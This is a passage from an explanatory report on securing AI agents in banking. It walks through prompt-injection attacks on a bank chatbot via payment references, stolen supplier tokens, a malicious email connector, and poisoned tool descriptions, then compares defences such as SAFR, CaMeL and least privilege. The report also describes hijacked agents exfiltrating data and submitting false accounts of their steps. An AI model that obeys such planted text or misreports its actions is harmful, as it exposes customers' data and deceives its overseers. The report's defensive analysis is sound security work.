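Positive Security's transfer demonstration showed that the chatbot would assemble working code from two payments, but not that an ordinary question would set off the attack. According to its summary, a customer could do so by asking the chatbot to list the month's transactions, but in the recorded demonstration the user's prompt repeated some of the instructions from the payment references. Positive Security explained that it was wary of sending many more test payments through a live bank. Blue41's two-cent test makes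 it plausible that an ordinary question would be enough, since one was enough there for the model to follow a stranger's text.

Positive Security left two further risks untested. The bank's system automatically forwarded one test conversation to a human employee. If the employee's software displayed the chat in the same way, the code could have run with that person's access, which might cover many customers. The bank also advertised AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. Those agents might have flagged the test payments, or an attacker might have been able to manipulate them too.

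Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and followed up on 15 July after hearing nothing. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes after the second message and announced a fix about two and a half hours later. In a quick retest that afternoon, the page now seemed to encode every answer. Positive Security published its account on 10 August.

The bank had at first misclassified the flaw as one that a user could exploit only against themselves. That judgement would have been reasonable if the chatbot had read only its user's messages, but it also read invoices and payment references.

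### The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to other services. For example, Drift can save a conversation as a sales lead in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. To make these connections, Salesloft held access tokens for its customers' accounts. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens and used them without needing to talk to the chatbot.

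The break-in had started months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Between March and June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. But FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, told its members in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the attackers had probably obtained the tokens through phishing. Mandiant's account is more reliable because it comes from an investigation of Salesloft's systems.

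Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what followed:

1. From 8 August or earlier, the attackers used the tokens to query many companies' Salesforce databases. They first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported the records. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases.
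2. On 9 August they used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
3. They searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to further systems, and deleted records of their queries. They left the main logs intact.
4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. The known thefts had by then gone on for at least ten days.
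5. On 28 August Google warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, whichever service it opened.

Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also covered Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, among hundreds of services. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack calls the weakness behind such attacks "authorization sprawl". An intruder with a valid token can move between connected systems using only the access the token's owner already has, so the activity often looks normal. Multi-factor authentication did not help, because a company grants a token once and the program then uses it without logging in again.

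FINRA counted more than 700 affected organisations and knew that several of them supplied its member firms. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* is an unofficial list of about 30 companies that made public statements. It includes Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, CyberArk and Zscaler, but no banks. Most of the listed companies reported losing business contact details or support cases. At Elastic, a search-software company, the attackers may have been able to read one mailbox, where a few emails contained passwords or keys that might still have worked.

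The support cases are the most worrying part for a bank. Customers had pasted passwords and keys into them when asking for help, so the cases became a source of logins for other systems. A fraud case log could have the same problem, since analysts and customers add whatever seems relevant.

### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, had described this weakness in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) on 26 April 2025, while the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. He wrote that the bank's suppliers had suffered several security incidents in the previous three years. JPMorgan had cut off some of the compromised suppliers while it dealt with the damage.

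Opet's main technical argument is that companies used to keep several layers of software between outside services and their internal databases, but many modern services now receive a token that opens the internal system directly. Opet gives the example of an AI service that organises employees' calendars and has "read only" access to the company's email. If an attacker compromises the service, that limited permission is enough to read confidential messages. Opet objects that such connections merge authentication and authorization into one simple step, so anyone who has the token gets the access. Opet thinks AI agents make the problem worse by spreading these connections quickly. Suppliers also have their own suppliers, which a bank may know nothing about.

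The Drift case closely fits Opet's argument, including the part about email, but his remedy is harder to apply. He urged companies to reject such connections until suppliers offer something better, and named some existing options, such as running the supplier's software on the customer's own systems. JPMorgan is large enough to make demands of a software company, but a small bank may have to accept the supplier's terms or do without the product. Opet also wrote little about the customers' part in the problem. A bank usually decides which data to share with a supplier, and it can refuse a request for a token that gives broad access.

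### The email connector that copied every message

Developers rarely write every connector themselves. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It gives agents and tools a common way to connect, so developers don't have to build a separate link for each pair. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "send email", to any compatible agent.

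In September 2025 the security company Koi found a malicious MCP server that appeared to come from Postmark, a service that sends email on behalf of companies. Someone had copied Postmark's public code and released it under the same name, "postmark-mcp", on npm, a public collection of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly. The sixteenth, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

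OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded the package as malicious nine days later. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies developers had already installed kept working. Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and that its real service was unaffected.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week. Koi calls its figures a guess and sells a product that screens packages, so the true number may well be lower. Neither source names a bank among the victims.

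The method of this attack matters more than its scale. When an agent asked the package to send a reply to a customer, the package would send it, along with an extra copy to another address, and report success. The model could not see the extra copy, and a check on the recipient it proposed would find the right address. The bank could have caught the copy only later, for example on the server that finally sent the message. Testing the package before installing it would also have missed the change if the bank tested one of the first 15 versions and then accepted the sixteenth automatically.

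The same thing could happen with any email package, whether or not it used MCP. MCP adds a separate risk in the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. These enter the model's context along with the user's request, so someone who can edit a description can give the model instructions. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* relays a warning from Microsoft with a hypothetical finance example, in which an attacker changes the description of an invoice tool. The agent then uses an analyst's permissions to collect invoice files and sends them to an outside server, while giving the analyst a normal-looking answer. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack that made an AI coding assistant send private credentials to an outsider.

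The two attacks need different defences, although PYMNTS describes them together and calls the extra line in the Postmark email package a "hidden instruction". A model could be trained to distrust a tool's description, but that would not have stopped the Postmark line, which was ordinary program code that the model never read.

Some companies that banks depend on for information already use MCP. PYMNTS reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, used MCP-based agents to cut the time it takes to prepare a credit memo from 40 hours to two minutes. Dun & Bradstreet connected its database on companies' creditworthiness to Anthropic's Claude. PYMNTS also reports that banks' own agents usually connect through MCP, but it gives no figure.

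### Incidents at banks and suppliers in 2026

Attacks on packages grew much larger in 2026. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* attributes two of them to a North Korean group. In late March, the group added malicious code to axios, a popular package for sending web requests. On 17 June, it used one developer's compromised account to add malicious code to more than 140 packages related to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says these attacks appeal to criminals who want money because compromising a few popular packages can open thousands of systems at once. It cites Wiz's estimate that an attack on two other common packages, debug and chalk, reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

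In November an extortion group called n0n published data about customers of JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard. All three firms said the attackers had broken into outside suppliers. Slashdot's *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Disclose Cyberattack On Third-Party Vendors* (2026) quotes a Reuters review that found more than 16,000 customer email addresses in the JPMorgan data and 124 that appeared to belong to bank employees. Reuters could not confirm the data was genuine. According to IntelFusions' *Crew leaks JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard customer data* (2026), similar formatting suggests that the files came from a single supplier, possibly one that handles card perks such as restaurant reservations.

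The firms said that the thieves took no payment data. KBY Technologies' *Chase, Visa, Mastercard Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar examined the Visa and Mastercard samples and found mobile numbers alongside dated airline, hotel and restaurant bookings. A fraudster can still use these details to call customers and pose convincingly as a bank employee.

SOCRadar suspects a link to an October attack on customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, but nobody has confirmed it. These customers had given Qubole's cloud account standing permission to access their own accounts. An attacker with credentials from Qubole's side used that permission to read data and collect passwords and keys. In most of the environments Wiz examined, nobody else had used the permission that month, so the customers had apparently stopped using the connection without closing it.

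Three other cases from the summer show different kinds of dependence on outsiders:

- In August New York's financial regulator acknowledged that a flaw in a supplier's IT software had affected some of the firms it oversees. It had earlier warned banks about the flaw, according to Pape (2026), in *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*.
- Thieves took 153 million driving licences from IDScan. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, treats the theft as a consequence of a whole industry relying on a few suppliers. It could also weaken account recovery at any bank that accepts a photograph of a licence as proof of identity.
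- About 680 Revolut customers were affected by a breach that began with a stolen government password. The failure was in the queue through which the bank receives legal requests, as Pape (2026), in *Revolut's breach began with a stolen government password*, reports. An agent that processed such a queue would face the same difficulty, because the request would come from a genuine official account.

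Banks can't always install every security fix at once. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that during November's outages at American banks and other organisations, banking executives and National Security Agency sources told Congress that hurried security updates were to blame. AI models had been finding flaws so quickly that organisations tried to install many patches together, and some older systems could not handle them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also links some of the outages to faulty patches.

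### Would a model immune to injection have helped?

These cases suggest that the system around the model is a bigger weakness than the model itself. An attacker with a stolen token can export records in bulk, without having to find wording that gets an agent to reveal them one conversation at a time. Flaws in the surrounding system are also easier to fix permanently. Encoding the chatbot's answers stops the browser from running code in them, even when an injection succeeds. A better model only makes each injection less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying.

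A useful test is whether each of these attacks would still have worked if the model never followed instructions from outsiders.

| Incident or test | What the attacker used | Would an immune model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive Security, invoice (2026 test) | Code in a payee's name | Not reliably: it could repeat the name as plain data, and the page would run it |
| Positive Security, payment references (2026 test) | Disguised code that the model had to decode | Probably, if only the references asked for the decoding |
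| Salesloft Drift (2025) | A supplier's stolen access tokens | No |
| Postmark impersonation (2025) | A line of code in a connector | No |
| Invariant Labs (2025 test) | Instructions in a tool's description | Yes, if it also distrusted tool descriptions |
| axios and Mastra packages (2026) | Malicious code in packages | No |
| Qubole's customers (2026) | A supplier's standing access | No |
| JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard (2026) | Unnamed suppliers, method not public | Probably not |
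| New York firms (2026) | A flaw in a supplier's IT software | Probably not |
| IDScan (2026) | Method unclear | Probably not |
| Revolut (2026) | A stolen government password | Probably not |

Most of the answers are "no" or "probably not", so a model immune to injection would not be enough to protect a bank. But the table can't show how common each kind of attack is, because it covers attacks on software and suppliers, where the model is least likely to matter. Companies also have to disclose many ordinary data thefts, while the only visible sign of a successful injection may be an odd answer.

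Many of these incidents could have happened to a bank that had no AI agent, since attackers stole tokens and tampered with packages long before language models. Attacks that would have failed without an agent show what it adds to a bank's risk. Positive Security's payment references are the clearest case. The payment network had banned the dangerous characters, and an ordinary page would have shown the abbreviations as meaningless text. They became dangerous code only because a model followed an outsider's instructions to decode them. Similarly, the EchoLeak flaw in how Copilot's answers loaded images was of little use to an outsider until an email could steer the model. In both cases, the model followed instructions hidden in data that anyone can send, which let an attacker exploit an old kind of flaw.

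The reply is right about where much of the new risk comes from, but it understates what an agent adds to the older risks. Every connection needs another token and often another package. Salesloft held so many tokens because its customers wanted the chatbot to work with their other systems. Some injections also don't depend on a software flaw. If Blue41's fake login request had appeared as plain text, encoding would not have stopped it.

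A bank should also reconsider how it ranks the flaws it already knows about. Security teams often give low priority to a flaw that only a logged-in user can trigger, as Positive Security's bank first did. Once an agent reads email or payment references on that user's behalf, a stranger may be able to trigger the flaw by sending a one-cent transfer.

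## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

The attackers in the Salesloft Drift case could request 10,000 support cases in a single query because the stolen tokens permitted it. A token that gave access to one customer's record for ten minutes would have been much less useful to them. Least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its current task needs, limits the damage whether an attacker has stolen a token or misled a model.

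An employee's permissions usually change when she changes jobs, but an agent's access has to change with each new task, which may be every few seconds. The disputed-payment agent might serve thousands of customers in a month, but it never needs more than one customer's records at a time.

### Least privilege for an agent

A bank cannot properly limit an agent that shares its login with other programs. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by security specialists from European banks and insurers for the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), recommends giving each agent a separate service identity and setting stricter rules for tools that write data than for tools that only read it.

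The agent's identity should have little permanent access. Open Security Architecture, a public library of security designs, recommends tokens that cover specific operations and expire when the session ends. When a complaint arrives, ordinary software could identify the customer and issue a token that can only read that customer's record and expires when the run ends. The library's design also puts each session in its own process, so that a hijacked session cannot read another customer's data from the computer's memory.

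Even one customer's record contains more than most tasks need. In the hypothetical attack by the fake electronics shop, the "read account" tool returned the customer's contact details and three months of transactions. If the tool had returned only her payments to that shop, the attacker would have learned nothing beyond the £340 payment the shop had received from her.

Caps on money and volume limit the harm when an agent misuses a permission it needs. A refund tool needs caps on each payment, on the total for each customer and on the total for the agent, because with only a cap on each payment, an attacker could repeat small refunds indefinitely. The number of customer records an agent can look up also needs a cap. If handling a complaint never takes more than 20 lookups, software can stop the run at the 21st.

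The bank can also restrict where the agent's output goes. It can let the email tool send only to the address on the customer's record, and have the page that displays answers block links and images from sites outside a short approved list. Someone has to examine every entry on that list, because an approved site can still pass data elsewhere. In the EchoLeak attack, the data left through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch other web addresses on request.

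### Why the limit should be outside the model

Instructing an agent to email only the customer makes an email to anyone else less likely. To make it impossible, the bank could set the email server to reject every other address, though an attacker could still get around this if they can change the setting or the address on the customer's record.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compared stricter instructions with limits enforced by software, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and four styles of attack. With no defence, an agent built on a DeepSeek model carried out 4.3% of 576 attacks. Stricter instructions cut this to 1.9%, and software limits cut it to 0.5%. Chance could explain part of the difference between the two defences. But the same instructions had stopped every attack in the paper's own test environment, and they did not do so on AgentDojo's tasks. The software limits also let some attacks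 through, presumably because their rules covered only the actions that the rules' author had thought of.

The software limits lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 86.6% to 79.7%, while stricter instructions did not reduce it. The crudest limit made the model choose its tools before it read any outside data, and software then disabled the others. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks.

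*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to approved payees. The two models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, resisted all 20 attacks on their own, so the gateway had no successful attacks to stop. It did block one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and because the test was so small, that reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%. An approved list blocks the most legitimate payments when the job often involves paying someone new. Refunds rarely involve a new payee, since the bank can return the money to the card that paid.

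An attacker who cannot steal through an agent may still be able to stop it from working, and payment limits do not address that harm. In the same test, Fable 5 without the gateway made none of the attackers' payments, but it also completed none of its own tasks while under attack.

### Singapore's framework for checking each action

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names the eight firms that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR adds a runtime check outside the model, after an agent decides to act but before it does so.

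Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* and Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, describe the parts of the process, which work as follows:

1. The agent's proposed action goes into a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes a trace of the tools the agent has called, the data it has retrieved and the checks it has made.
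2. Software matches the agent against a register of known agents. Nothing else happens until it finds a match.
3. The software retrieves the rules that apply from a "controls repository". These may come from the bank's policies, regulation, the terms of a product or a customer's own instructions. Some rules have definite answers, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. Others require an estimate, such as whether the evidence is good enough.
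4. A "disposition engine" compares the action with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. An audit log records the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. The software can add to this log but not rewrite it, and any tampering should be evident.

The four outcomes would apply to the disputed-payment agent roughly like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Invented example |
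|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | Reading the disputed payment |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, and the software flags it for review | A £20 refund to a customer who has already had one this month |
| Escalate | The action waits for a human to approve it | A £340 refund |
| Deny | The software blocks the action | An email to the shop containing the customer's details |

According to Boksic, the choice depends on five factors: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The list is useful because it also covers actions that don't involve money, such as changing a phone number.

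Boksic notes that the white paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope. A sophisticated injection could make the agent submit a false but consistent account of its steps. For example, a hijacked model might write that the customer confirmed her new address by phone. The check would not catch this unless software looked for the call in the telephone system's records. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. Treblle, which published Boksic's article, sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound.

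According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can install the check by building the agent to produce a governance record before each action, or by using a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests. A gateway receives the actual request, so a hijacked model cannot misstate the recipient. The gateway still needs a reliable source for the reason behind the request.

SAFR is a non-binding industry framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. MAS is setting its supervisory expectations for AI separately. Another legal commentary, Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, nevertheless tells firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape supervision.

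Firms have so far applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management, and drafting material for clients. These uses differ from handling a complaints inbox, where strangers write much of what the agent reads.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

SAFR checks an action after the model has proposed it. Other designs stop untrusted text from influencing which actions the model proposes. The principle behind them is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any harmful action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out this principle and describes six patterns that apply it to different degrees.

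| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the set, by writing the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details of a call, such as the text of an email |
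| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the content that passes through the program |
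| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as the database query |

The right pattern depends on who might attack. For a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They treat the shop's own data as fairly safe, so the main danger is what the user types. A bank cannot assume the same of a transaction history, because outsiders can write the payment references in it.

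One proposal for an email assistant is to fix its plan in advance. This should make the assistant only slightly less useful, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger has written. But if the plan is to "reply to this email", hidden text in the email can still change what the reply says. It could even make the assistant include confidential data in the reply, encoded in characters that the screen does not display.

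### How CaMeL would handle the disputed payment

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, turned the code-then-execute pattern into a working system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the disputed-payment agent, it might run as follows:

1. A planning model receives the bank's instruction to handle a disputed payment, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program that extracts the amount, date and shop from the email, looks up the payment and replies to the customer.
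2. Ordinary software runs the program. For the extraction step, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the three values.
3. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The amount came from an untrusted email. The payment record may go only to the bank and the customer.
4. Before each tool call, a short piece of code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A reply to the customer passes. An email to the shop fails, because the shop may not read the payment record.

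The labels are necessary because separating the two models is not enough. If the program asked the quarantined model for the customer's email address, planted text could make it return the attacker's address instead. The program would then send the data to the attacker, even though the planning model never read the planted text.

CaMeL normally treats the user's request as trusted and generates a program from it. The disputed-payment agent has no trusted user, because the customer may be lying and her email may include text written by the shop. The bank therefore has to write the request itself. Its developers could then write the program once and reuse it for every complaint, using a language model only to extract the details. This would sacrifice some of the agent's flexibility, but disputed payments are routine enough that the bank might not need it.

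These limits also depend on correct labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that none of the systems they surveyed specified in enough detail how to assign them. A developer who labelled everything in the bank's own database as trusted would let payment references through unchecked.

Data can leak without breaking a label rule, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. In a simple example, a program sends a customer a standard message only if her file contains an open fraud alert. The message includes nothing secret, but a suspect who receives it can work out that the alert exists.

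CaMeLoT, the September 2026 successor by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that tests rules against all those paths. One of its rules for payments is:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**A** means "on all paths" and **G** means "at every point", so the rule forbids the agent from ever sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Rules can also require something to happen later. For example, a bank could require that every dispute the agent opens ends in a decision or goes to an employee. CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot naturally express this kind of requirement. If a program breaks a rule, the planning model receives the path that broke it and tries again.

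Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool rules this way, including all five for banking. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them then. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that they expected CaMeL to miss, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can catch unsafe plans the simplified version misses, but not how often this would matter in practice.

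*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents. If one agent reads planted text in a database and passes it to a coordinator, both treat it as untrusted data. Alhindi's simulated payments team lacked this protection when its agents passed along a supplier's false bank details.

### Security results and lost work

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results and their own test of Progent, which checks each tool call against permission rules. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written attacks.

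| Design and test | Attack success without / with the design | Tasks completed without / with the design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | – / 0% | 84% / 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo with no attacks | – / – | – / 51% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| CaMeL, new attacks | 17.5% / 2.5% | – / 27.5% | *The Devil is in the Context* |
| Progent, AgentDojo banking | 19.0% / 1.9% | 31.9% / 31.9% | Narisetty and colleagues |
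| Progent, average of three AgentDojo workplaces | 25.8% / 4.2% | 45.2% / 27.1% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The designs consistently reduce attacks in these tests, but the loss in performance varies widely. CaMeL's original figures suggest a modest drop of seven percentage points in tasks completed, with nearly three times as much text for the models to process. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed only 49 of 97 tasks. In many of the others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, though a stronger model would probably do better.

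The rules themselves caused more problems in banking. CaMeL completed six of the 16 banking tasks, and both it and CaMeLoT blocked another six, even though there was no attack. A task such as paying the bill in a file needs an amount or a payee from untrusted data, which the rules forbid. These open-ended tasks are also riskier. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user had left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% where the user had specified everything.

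A good filter can sometimes offer a better balance between security and usefulness. Against the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% succeed and kept task completion at 90%. CaMeL let 2.5% succeed, but task completion was 27.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 40 cases, which would mean that two more attacks succeeded against PromptArmor than against CaMeL. A bank might accept the filter for an agent that reads opening hours, but not for one that issues refunds.

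Few researchers have tested these designs against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that presented a harmful action as routine and already authorised, to mislead the language model that updates Progent's rules. Its average success rate was 2.6%, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried one kind of attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the politer wording may have been less persuasive. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

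*INFUSE* found no measurable security gain from Progent or a simplified version of CaMeL when the agent could run commands on a computer. Progent also cut completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the paper gives figures. These results apply only to those adaptations, but in general a tool that runs almost any command is hard to restrict without making it useless. A bank can restrict its agents more easily if it gives them narrow tools, such as "read this customer's payments to this shop".

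### The European banks' list of controls

EFR is broader than SAFR but less detailed. It lists controls for six risks: unauthorised use of tools, indirect prompt injection, suppliers, weakening human oversight, faulty agent memory, and agents that destabilise markets by reacting in the same way. Its advice on tools is similar to SAFR's. It recommends that software check amounts and payees against fixed rules before a tool runs, and that the bank "not rely on LLM reasoning alone".

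For example, a bank can stop an attacker from using a refund tool to make a large transfer, even if its software doesn't recognise the attack. Only an agent whose identity has the permission "refund:write" can call the tool. Separate software blocks any refund that changes the receiving account or exceeds a set amount, and it logs every attempt and raises an alert.

EFR also recommends controls for accidental mistakes and repeated requests. Each refund can carry a unique number so that the bank pays it only once, even if the agent submits it again after an error. For an irreversible action, software can prepare the action first and complete it only after the checks pass. Payment systems have long used both techniques, and they are more useful when an agent retries failed steps.

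The advice on prompt injection is less convincing. In EFR's example, an invoice contains hidden instructions to delete the bank's logs. Software removes the hidden text and phrases that look like instructions, then a validator rejects any plan that includes "delete logs". The fake shop's attack on the disputed-payment agent uses only the agent's ordinary tools, so the plan would contain no step as obviously harmful for the validator to reject.

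EFR proposes stronger controls than SAFR on what an agent carries from one task to the next. It would let a fraud agent store rules for future decisions only if they came from trusted, signed sources, and would hold back anything the agent had inferred until someone validated it. This would have kept the fake shop's false "genuine" note from influencing the next case. EFR would also prevent agents from changing their own permissions, policies or logs. The paper offers these controls as illustrations and does not test them, and even the banks whose staff contributed are not required to adopt them.

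### Permissions for the disputed-payment agent

The agent originally had four tools with few limits. A tighter version, with an added tool for small refunds, could look like this. The amounts are invented.

| Tool | Limit | What enforces it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | The current complaint only, without hidden text or remote images | Email connector | Make false claims about the payment |
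| Read account | This customer's payments to the named shop, with no balance or contact details; access ends with the run | Customer database | Make the agent look up the wrong shop |
| Search case log | Removed; the bank's fraud system sends difficult cases to an employee | Case system, which gives the agent no access | Mislead the employee with the complaint itself |
| Send email | Only to the address on record before the complaint arrived; no links, attachments or unapproved phone numbers | Email server | Influence the wording of the reply |
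| Refund payment | Only to the original card; up to £50, once a month per customer and £4,000 a day in total | Payment system | Obtain small refunds with false claims |
| Close alert, change contact details | Not available | The receiving systems, which reject the agent's identity | Ask an employee to do it instead |

None of these limits depends on the model's judgement. Even if the fake shop's text hijacks the model completely, the agent can read only the customer's payments to that shop. It cannot see the analyst's note or write to the shop. If the customer is the fraudster, she cannot learn about the investigation from the agent, because the agent has no information about it.

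These limits make the agent less convenient. Without access to the case log, it cannot tell a worried customer that the bank has linked her payment to two similar complaints. An employee has to approve the £340 refund because it is over the limit. Restricting the agent to old addresses will also inconvenience a customer who has just changed her email, though the bank could let the agent use the new address after a few days.

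Misleading advice is the hardest remaining problem. Planted text could make the agent tell the customer that the payment is genuine and that she doesn't need to do anything. The email would go to the right person and contain no forbidden link, so it would pass every check. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent such harms. The bank could use fixed templates in which the agent fills in only the amount and date. This would protect the customer better but make replies less helpful, and the agent could still choose the wrong template.

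A dishonest customer can also misuse a permitted action without prompt injection, by claiming not to recognise a payment she made. The caps limit how much a gang can take this way. If the gang controls *m* accounts and each is allowed *n* refunds of up to *a* pounds, it can take at most *a* × *n* × *m* pounds. If the agent can pay out only *D* pounds a day, the gang also cannot take more than *D* × *t* pounds in *t* days. With 500 accounts and one £50 refund each, the refund limits would allow a loss of £25,000, but the daily cap of £4,000 means that a bank that notices after three days would lose at most £12,000.

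If the agent refuses all further refunds once it reaches the daily cap of £4,000, the gang can use up the allowance each morning and leave honest customers without refunds for the rest of the day. The bank could avoid this by passing later requests to employees, provided it has enough employees to handle them.

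## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

Once the disputed-payment agent reaches its daily refund cap, the remaining requests go to employees. The £340 refund also goes to employees because it exceeds the amount the agent can approve on its own. Both arrangements depend on employees having time to check each request and being able to see evidence that the attacker did not write.

People can oversee an agent by approving actions in advance, reviewing a sample afterwards, watching for unusual activity, or stopping the agent and reversing what it has done. The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy, because an instant payment reaches the recipient's account within seconds and a bank cannot count on recalling an email.

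| Oversight | When it works | What it can catch or limit | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the payment or email leaves | A wrong payee, amount or address | Anything the reviewer cannot see or does not check |
| Reviewing a sample | Hours or days afterwards | Mistakes that the agent makes often | A handful of attacks among thousands of actions |
| Watching for anomalies | Seconds or minutes after a pattern appears | Unusual amounts, tools or numbers of lookups | A single action that looks normal |
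| Stopping and reversing | After somebody notices a problem | Further harm, and changes inside the bank's own systems | Settled payments, sent emails and disclosed data |

A random sample of 1% of an agent's actions will usually miss a small number of bad ones. That may be tolerable for clumsy wording in replies, but not for changes to customers' phone numbers.

Anomaly monitoring is faster, but it usually can't detect a pattern until the agent has taken several actions. The Financial Stability Board suggests looking for agents that query databases they don't need for their task or open more customer records than necessary. An agent that takes 50,000 actions a day takes about 35 a minute. If an employee needs ten minutes to read an alarm and stop the agent, the agent will take about 350 more actions.

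A bank can delay agent actions that it can't undo, so that staff have more time to cancel them if an alarm goes off. It might hold the agent's outgoing emails for a few minutes, or its first payment to a new payee until the next day.

### The Financial Stability Board's June draft

The Board's June 2026 consultation says that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as a firm uses more agents, so an agent may depart from the firm's intentions before anyone can intervene. It adds that agents may change their own objectives in response to what they find, that some errors appear only after an agent goes live, and that unauthorised actions can be difficult or impossible to undo.

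The Financial Stability Board described four common forms of human oversight, which differ in how often a person makes the decision:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. The draft's example is a health insurance claim, where accuracy may matter more than speed.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for instance when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated.
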